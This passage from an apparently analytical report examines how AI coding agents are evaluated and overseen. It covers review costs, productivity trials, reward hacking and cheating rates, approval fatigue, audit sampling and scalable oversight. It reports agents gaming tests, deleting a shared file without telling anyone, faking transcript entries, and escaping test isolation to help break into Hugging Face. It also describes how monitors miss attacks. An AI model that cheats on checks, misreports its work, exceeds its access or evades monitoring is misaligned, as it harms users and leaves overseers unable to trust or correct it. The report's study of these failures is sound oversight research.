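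Houck would rather fix code review than replace it. He thinks teams should first adopt habits that research has long recommended, such as small changes, clear explanations and protected time for reviewers. He cites a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers, in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of their changes. Once teams have better habits, AI can handle routine checks and point out risky changes. In research by Houck and colleagues, developers wanted that kind of help but did not want AI to merge changes or take final responsibility.

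Neither Houck nor Laycock has tested one approach against the other. The conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected give Houck some support, because people did use review to learn. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were questions about what the code did or why, while over 95% of comments from AI reviewers proposed improvements or reported defects. But the share of such questions fell to 17% when people reviewed agent-written code. Asking why may be less useful when no colleague made the decision. As agents write more of the code, review may become a worse way to learn, which would make Laycock's earlier conversations more attractive.

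Those conversations also take time, and pair programming occupies two people at once. The agent may not follow the agreed design. Reviewing by exception also brings back the problem of triage, because the shop's team would have seen nothing exceptional about a four-line discount. A short discussion beforehand might have prevented the delivery mistake, and a human review afterwards might have caught it, but only if somebody taking part remembered that free delivery starts at $95. For this mistake, the timing matters less than whether anyone involved still knows how the checkout works.

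## How should coding assistants be evaluated if human attention is scarce?

Firms usually compare coding assistants by the lines they write, the pull requests that developers merge with their help, or the problems they solve on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic tests. None of these measures includes the time people spend reading the results. If one assistant solves a problem in 10 lines and another takes 200, the second scores higher on lines written, even though it gives a colleague twenty times as much to read. A merged pull request counts once, whether the reviewer needed two minutes or two hours.

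A target for merged pull requests can reward a team for reading less. Suppose the online shop's reviewers have 10 hours a week in total and spend half an hour on each of 20 pull requests. If management asks for 40, they can meet the target by finding another 10 hours, halving the time they spend on each, or studying 20 and approving the other 20 unread, and the score is the same in every case. The company with the doubling target met its goal while the share of pull requests with a human review fell. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* warns that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient.

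### Timing the whole task

Timing complete tasks is better because it includes the time a developer spends writing prompts, reading the answers and repairing them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, did this in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

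The tools have changed too much for the 19% figure to describe today's agents. But the mistaken belief is still a good reason not to evaluate an assistant by asking its users how much time it saves.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

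Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that AI shortens from 4 hours to 3.6, and two that it shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI cuts the total from 72 hours to 32.8, a saving of 54%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

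It is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks that developers cannot choose, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

METR (2026) also tried a method without a comparison group, analysing 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results, and METR divided this by the time each person had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher ratios, a pattern that a trial of one task at a time would miss.

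METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on productivity gains. People often use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as a tool that is nice to have. An agent that does 20 hours of such work in two hasn't saved anyone 18 hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes the same point about its estimates of the engineering time behind code written with Codex. The ratios also leave out meetings and other work that agents don't speed up.

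The method also undercounts reading time, because it counts a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed a message during it. Someone who reads a diff for half an hour without typing adds nothing to the total, and neither does a colleague who reviews the change later. The ratio could therefore look best where reading takes the most time.

Opinion surveys avoid these technical problems, but they rely on people's impressions, which were wrong in the first trial. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such impressions had been.

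### Would a maintainer merge it?

Benchmark tests are cheaper than trials, but they only check what a program does. METR (2026) examined how much such tests miss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems whose tests people had checked for fairness. Four maintainers from three of the open-source projects behind those problems reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed solutions), nearly all of which had passed the tests. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it and gave a reason if they would not.

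The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. This shows how much maintainers' judgements vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. METR also estimated the length of task at which Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, succeeds half the time. It was about 50 minutes of human work when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

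The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking code elsewhere in the project, or for not properly solving the problem despite passing the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

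This result isn't a limit on what agents can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style, and newer models may do better. The setting was also artificial, since maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. But METR also asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

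Benchmark tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a real pull request may check for one particular solution and reject others that work. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. Comparing these times would show whether the agents had saved any work, but the published results cover only the maintainers' judgements of the patches.

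### When does delegating pay?

Suppose a task takes w hours by hand. A developer gives it to an agent instead and spends c hours on writing the instructions and reviewing the result. The developer accepts the work with probability p and otherwise does the task by hand. The average cost in human time is then

```
by hand:    w
delegated:  c + (1 − p) × w

delegating pays when  c < p × w
```

If a task takes 4 hours by hand and the developer accepts the agent's work 60% of the time, prompting and review together must take less than 2.4 hours to save time on average. If they take 1.5 hours, the average total is 3.1 hours, which saves 0.9 hours. If they take 3 hours, the average total is 4.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

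Short tasks leave much less time for instruction and review. A developer who could write the shop's discount in 20 minutes, and who accepts such changes 90% of the time, can spend up to 18 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work before delegating stops saving time. The agent's speed hardly matters, because the developer can do something else while it writes the code.

The limit stays the same if the developer sends failed work back to the agent until it succeeds. If attempts succeed independently, the average number of attempts is 1/p, so the average total time is c/p, which is less than w exactly when c is less than p × w. When delegation saves time, retrying saves more. With 1.5 hours per attempt, the average is 2.5 hours rather than 3.1. But agents often fail twice for the same reason, so the second attempt may have a lower chance of success.

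A benchmark score is a poor substitute for p, the probability that the developer will accept the agent's result. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks but the developer would accept only half of those results, p is 0.4, and the time available for a four-hour task drops from 3.2 hours to 1.6.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises bad work. Suppose 10% of accepted changes contain a fault that later takes 8 hours to repair, and that hand-written code has no such faults. Each accepted change then saves 0.8 hours less on average, and the limit falls from 2.4 hours to 1.92 (0.6 × 3.2).

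This matters because a careless reviewer both raises p and lowers c. If the developer approves everything unread, the rule gives a saving of almost four hours per task, but the 40% of changes that a careful reviewer would have rejected go into the product. If each of those changes causes more than 10 hours of trouble on average, the developer would have been better off writing everything by hand.

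### When somebody else does the reviewing

The calculation changes when the person who uses the agent is not the person who reviews its work. Suppose an employee spends half an hour on the instructions for each change and submits the result without checking it. A colleague spends 2.5 hours reviewing each change and again accepts 60% of them. Writing such a change by hand takes the employee 4 hours, and the colleague reviews it in half an hour.

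| Average hours per task | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Colleague | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Both | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The employee saves almost half the time and would truthfully recommend the agent in a survey. But the colleague loses more time than the employee saves. The pair saves time overall only if the review takes less than 2.2 hours.

Even that limit holds only if everyone's time is equally valuable. If the colleague is one of the few people who understand the checkout, an hour of review may hold up more work than an hour of coding. Counting each of the colleague's hours double lowers the limit on review from 2.2 hours to 1.25.

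An open-source maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request may never have planned to make the change. In that case, the pull request saves the maintainer no writing time, and the review is worth the effort only if the change benefits the project.

### Passing the tests by cheating

Tests can reduce the time people spend on review, but only if passing them means the agent did the work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Suppose the shop tests that a basket of exactly $100 comes to $90, and an agent adds a line that returns $90 for a $100 basket without changing the general rule. The test passes, but the shop still charges the wrong price when, say, a customer returns an item from a $100 basket.

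In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat. It put 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version of a scenario five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines its figures with others reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

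| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space.

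Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the large ones are not. A capable model also isn't necessarily honest. Claude Opus 5 found the most bugs when researchers tested AI reviewers on open-source code, but it cheated in about one in seven runs here.

Suppose two agents can each honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks. The first cheats on 5% of the rest and the second on half, and the tests miss all of the cheating. The first passes 62 tasks and the second passes 80, so the second looks better. But 97% of the first agent's passes are real, compared with 75% of the second's. A reviewer can reasonably skim the first agent's work but has to check the second's for tricks.

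*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, such as looking up published answers. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating is probably less common in ordinary programming, where the agent can seldom find the answer online.

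Cheating rates measured in tests may also be too low. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, but if a model cheats less when its instructions mention a test, buyers could underestimate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

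Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. A company that lets agents learn from old pull requests might therefore have to remove the rejected cheats from the record.

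An evaluation can make cheating harder by keeping some tests hidden and by checking whether the agent changed the ones it could see. Efroni's benchmark has flaws planted in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one. This takes no human reading time, but it can only count exploits of the planted flaws.

### Five agents compared

Differences between agents also show up after the merge. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed pull requests from five agents and from people for 90 days after developers merged them. The data come from popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025:

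| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin clearly differed from people: Codex's code was reverted less often than human code, and Devin's more often. Pooling the five agents gives a revert rate of about 7.7%, which suggests that AI-written code is a third less likely to need reverting than human code. But Codex supplied about three-quarters of those pull requests, so the average mostly reflects Codex and would have misled a firm that used it to choose Devin.

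The agents also took up different amounts of reviewers' time. Among the pull requests with review records, Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while Codex's and Devin's usually needed one or two quick ones. The median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code's pull requests, probably because they were so large, compared with 1 to 4 hours for the other agents'.

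These figures do not show which agent wrote the best code, because developers chose which tasks to give each agent and Codex may have had easier ones. The human changes came from only 810 of the 2,807 projects. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if certain commit messages appeared later in the history of the file it had changed most, so the count may include reverts of other changes to that file. All five products have also changed a lot since mid-2025. A firm choosing an agent today should run its own comparison, preferably with separate results for each kind of task.

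### Measures that include people's time

A firm could start by recording review minutes per accepted change, including the minutes spent on rejected changes. Suppose two agents each submit 100 changes. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of the first agent's changes and accept 60, and they spend 25 minutes on each of the second agent's changes and accept 90. The first agent requires 33 minutes of review per accepted change and the second requires 28, although the second agent's changes take longer to read. The measure should count the time of everybody who reads the change, including the person who instructed the agent.

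Reviewers can improve this score by not reading the changes, or by splitting one change into five small ones that each take less time. To guard against careless approval, a firm could occasionally give reviewers a change with a known fault and record whether they find it. This check takes more of the attention the firm is trying to save, and somebody must make sure the faulty change never reaches customers.

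To catch some of what a hasty review misses, the firm could count the hours people spend fixing or undoing each accepted change over the next 90 days. But the result would arrive three months later, when a new model may have replaced the one under test. Like a count of reverts, it would also leave out faults that nobody notices. And somebody would have to decide which earlier change caused each problem, which is hard when each change works properly on its own, as the shop's discount and delivery rule did.

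Automatic substitutes for repair hours can mislead. Kraishan counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and divided them by the number of lines in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's median pull request was also 9.5 times as long. That difference in length would produce nearly all of the roughly tenfold gap if both kinds of change needed the same number of later commits.

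Review time and repairs don't show whether anyone understands the new code, so a firm could ask the agent's user to explain a sample of changes without AI, much as the experiments on learning did. Questions that require a prediction are best, because they are harder to answer by repeating the agent's summary.

The quiz takes time from both the person answering and whoever writes the questions, and people may learn to prepare for it. A good answer also shows only what one developer understands, not what the whole team understands. The measure is most useful for code that somebody will have to change or repair later.

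The three measures are harder to game together than separately. A reviewer who approves everything unread will look fast, but will probably cause more repairs and explain the changes badly. The firm could randomly assign suitable tasks to two agents and compare the agents on all three measures. Because nobody would have to work without AI, the developers would have less reason to hold back their best tasks than METR's developers did. The firm could learn from such a trial which agent to buy, but not how much time either one saves compared with working by hand.

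## Can people oversee agents that take thousands of actions?

Measures like these apply to code that an agent submits as a pull request, which changes nothing until somebody merges it. Agents also run commands, send emails and move money. Those actions take effect at once, so a person who finds a mistake an hour later can only try to repair the damage.

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to refund every customer who was charged for delivery because of the discount. The agent searches the order database, lists the customers, issues the refunds and emails an apology. If it misreads the request and refunds every customer who has ever paid for delivery, the money goes out before anyone checks the list. The shop may recover some of the money, but it can't unsend the emails.

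Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that each look harmless. The agent saves the customers' names and addresses in a file, which is a normal step. Much later, the email program can't open the file, so the agent uploads it to a public file-sharing site. Someone who sees only the upload command has no reason to object unless they remember what the file contains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. After Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt.

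Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives more examples, adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to somebody else.

Most actions are much safer than this. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would still include about eight that appear irreversible. Claude also rated each action separately, so the study could not detect harm from a combination of actions.

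### How much time each kind of oversight takes

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in two hours, and a person needs ten seconds to read and judge one of them:

| Kind of oversight | Human time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 2.8 hours | The agent waits for every answer, and the person gets tired |
| Approve a plan | 15 minutes, say | The agent may depart from the plan |
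| Watch and interrupt | 2 hours | An action may finish before the person reacts |
| Read the whole record afterwards | 2.8 hours | The harm has already happened |

With ten such agents, approving every action would take 28 hours, and approving the plans would take two and a half hours. A person can run many agents at once only by approving plans.

A person can also set limits before the agent starts, which takes no more time if the agent goes on to take thousands of actions. The shop could let the agent read orders but cap each refund at $12. The cap would prevent a single large refund, but not 50,000 refunds of $12 to the wrong people.

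A sensible compromise is to approve the plan, set limits and have the agent stop only before irreversible actions. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, eight of every 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and a person could review them in 40 minutes at five minutes each. But this works only if software can identify which actions are irreversible. To flag the upload, it would have to take into account what was in the shop's file.

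### What overseers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents heavily, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put a lot of effort into the beginning and end of a task. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out plans with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. When one developer caught an agent going wrong, correcting it midway didn't help, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

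Many of the developers took shortcuts when reviewing. They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. Some trusted the agent most on the subjects they knew least about, including one who released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. Others were much stricter, and one read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked.

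The developers, interviewed in mid-2025, mostly gave agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect made watching unnecessary. Longer tasks give people more reason to watch but also take longer to watch, so people may not watch more. In a later survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. One person interviewed for that study said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

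Usage records from early 2026 show a similar pattern. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a person's messages.)

Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting were mostly ordinary. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). So interruptions show that a person was present, but they are weak evidence that the person would notice a dangerous command. Among agents that customers had built, people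 were less involved in the most complex tasks, where there was more to oversee. On those tasks, 67% of actions had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest.

### Approval fatigue

When a program keeps asking for permission, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user is trying to get their own work done while also judging whether each step is correct and safe.

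Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of commands.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain the decline during the session.

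An automatic check, in which an AI model judges each risky action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The tired testers blocked six that the check had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, replacing user approval. Anthropic designed the comparison and benefits when people leave its agents running. But the gap is so large that the check would probably still do better in an independent test than users who click approve out of habit.

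Careful human judgement is a harder standard for the check to meet. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history, and only the user knows whether they meant to allow it.

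People seem to engage more when a decision is about what they want. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Many of those rejected plans were probably turned down because the user wanted a different design, not because the user spotted a danger, but someone choosing between designs has at least read the plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* leaves three or four sessions running unattended, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

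### The ironies of automation

Haldar's point that automation takes away the routine work that would prepare programmers for emergencies comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar factories, where machines had taken over routine control and an operator was supposed to watch them and step in when something went wrong.

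Operators' physical skills fade without use. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Before automation, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in suddenly hasn't had that time, but is needed because something unusual has happened and the work takes more skill than normal.

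Watching doesn't work well either. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants sometimes made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a machine makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can handle, checking them as they happen is "an impossible task". The last irony she describes is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because the operator almost never gets to practise.

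Unlike a chemical plant or an aircraft in flight, an agent can usually be paused for an hour while someone thinks. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Her argument about fast reactions therefore matters less for most agents, but her argument about knowledge still applies, because pausing doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent did wrong.

An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about knowledge. It gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the available checks. People found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

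Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, years of supervising agents won't replace the skill people lose when they stop doing the work themselves.

People fixed 12 of 24 faults when one of these tasks came straight after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small too, but they suggest that seeing the agent fail makes people careful only briefly. Bainbridge had already rejected the remedy of making the machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

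She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that sounded absurd, giving them a simulator. For developers, the equivalent would be regularly writing and debugging some code without an agent. Decades later, Barry Strauch concluded in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that incidents and accidents had borne out her concerns and that the problems remained.

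### What the record can show

People who can't watch an agent work can still read its trajectory afterwards. In *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues considered eleven things that reviewers want to know about a change and identified which ones reviewers can learn from a trajectory.

The only question it fully answers is which agent, model and instructions produced the change. It partly answers nine others, including why the agent made the change, what else the agent tried and how it checked the result. It cannot show whether the review needs a specialist.

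Partial answers can still be useful. In the shop discount example, the trajectory would show whether the agent opened the file that sets the delivery charge. If it didn't, the reviewer has a good reason to open that file, which they wouldn't have had from the four-line diff alone. If the agent reports that all tests pass, the trajectory shows whether it ran them after its last edit, whether they were the project's own tests or ones it had written, and whether it changed any of them. The reviewer still has to judge whether those tests cover the change.

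A full trajectory is usually too long to read beside a diff. Estes and colleagues propose a short summary that links every line to a recorded step and labels the agent's stated reasons as its own explanation. They have not yet tested whether this helps reviewers.

People supervising an agent can believe a false report of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an agent that uses a web browser. While ordering a pizza, one participant's agent reported that it had put three items in the shopping cart. The cart contained two, but the participant believed the report.

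The researchers later built a display that listed the requirements of a task and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with another 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but not noticeably more accurately, and they were more confident when they missed one. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The 20 people in *From Watching to Steering* did become more accurate with a visual record. Whether a display helps may therefore depend on its design or the kind of task, though both studies were small.

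### Reading a sample

A company whose agents take a million actions a week might read a random 2% of them, or 20,000. At ten seconds each, that takes about 56 hours. If exactly one of the million is harmful, the chance that anyone reads it is 2%.

The chance of catching a harm rises if it happens repeatedly. If there are 35 harmful actions and each has a 2% chance of being read, the chance of missing all of them is 0.98³⁵, or 0.49, so somebody reads at least one about half the time. But the reader may not recognise the action as harmful. If they recognise it half the time, the chance of catching any one action falls to 1% (0.02 × 0.5), and the chance of catching at least one of the 35 falls to 30%.

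| Chance that the reader recognises harm | Catches a single harmful action | Catches at least one of 35 | Harmful actions needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 51% | 35 |
| 50% | 1% | 30% | 69 |
| 13.6% | 0.3% | 9% | 255 |

The last row uses the recognition rate of Anthropic's testers. Someone who has set aside time to read a sample would probably do better than a tester in the middle of other work, so that row is pessimistic.

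Sampling can therefore reveal repeated bad behavior but is likely to miss a rare disaster. It is also poor at finding harm that comes from a combination of steps. If a reader samples 2% of actions, the chance of seeing the shop's customer file being both saved and uploaded is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If the company instead has someone read 2% of its trajectories from beginning to end, the chance of seeing both steps rises to 2%, but the reader will connect them only if they still remember the file when they reach the upload.

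### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows how much human reviewers can have to read. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. It had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It seems they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

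Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The investigators also had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.)

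If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would contain nearly a billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would take another five weeks.

Reading even 2% of the transcripts would take more than seven months. The agents' plans were also spread across many transcripts, so a reader would often have to find both the agent that wrote a message and the agents that acted on it to understand what was going on.

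The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for the investigators to check properly. Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had, but they also list their reliance on often unreliable agents as one of its main limitations.

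The record was not entirely trustworthy either, because agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better fakes. Oversight that depends on a trajectory needs a record the agent can't alter.

### Using AI to judge AI

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes two versions of it. In an influential 2016 paper, the problem was how to train AI well with only limited human oversight. In a 2022 paper, it was how people can supervise systems that may be better than they are at most of the skills a task requires.

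In both cases, the usual answer is to have AI help people judge AI. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes two methods. In one, called debate, two capable models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. In the other, a model learns to criticise another model's work, such as its code, and a person considers the criticism. Judging an argument or a specific complaint may be much easier than solving the whole problem.

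Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output will overwhelm people long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The Hugging Face record supports this, since a patient expert could have understood most individual messages but nobody had the time. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher who says that people there have no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one produced.

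They also report that no leading AI company has documented using methods such as debate in its everyday work, although researchers have made progress in limited settings. Anthropic's automatic check, a simpler kind of AI oversight, is already widely used. It replaces the person's decision on most actions, whereas debate would improve that decision.

Replacing a person with AI can work better than giving them AI help. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. One common reason is that people accept the AI's advice when it is wrong. A company therefore can't assume that adding a person to an AI check will improve it, although the average includes many badly designed tools and doesn't rule out a good assistant.

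### Why trust the helper?

The strongest doubt about scalable oversight is whether people can trust a second model to check an agent's work when they can't check it themselves. This problem was acute for Wijk and colleagues, who analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident were running on. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying deliberately, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

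One way to earn trust in the assistant is to test whether it catches planted harm. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved its check in response, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had kept secret. Such tests measure how well the check catches the kinds of attack people thought to plant.

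It also helps to keep the agent from influencing the assistant. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the record before running its check, so the result depends on what the agent did and not on how well it argued. When the company left the explanations in, the check performed worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

An assistant can also point to evidence that is quick to verify. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether an AI monitor can find important choices that a long-running agent didn't mention to its user, and show where the evidence is. At the shop, a good monitor might report that the agent had decided to refund cancelled orders as well, and link to the database search where it did so. The owner could confirm that in a minute without trusting the monitor, but would still have to trust that it hadn't left out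 anything important.

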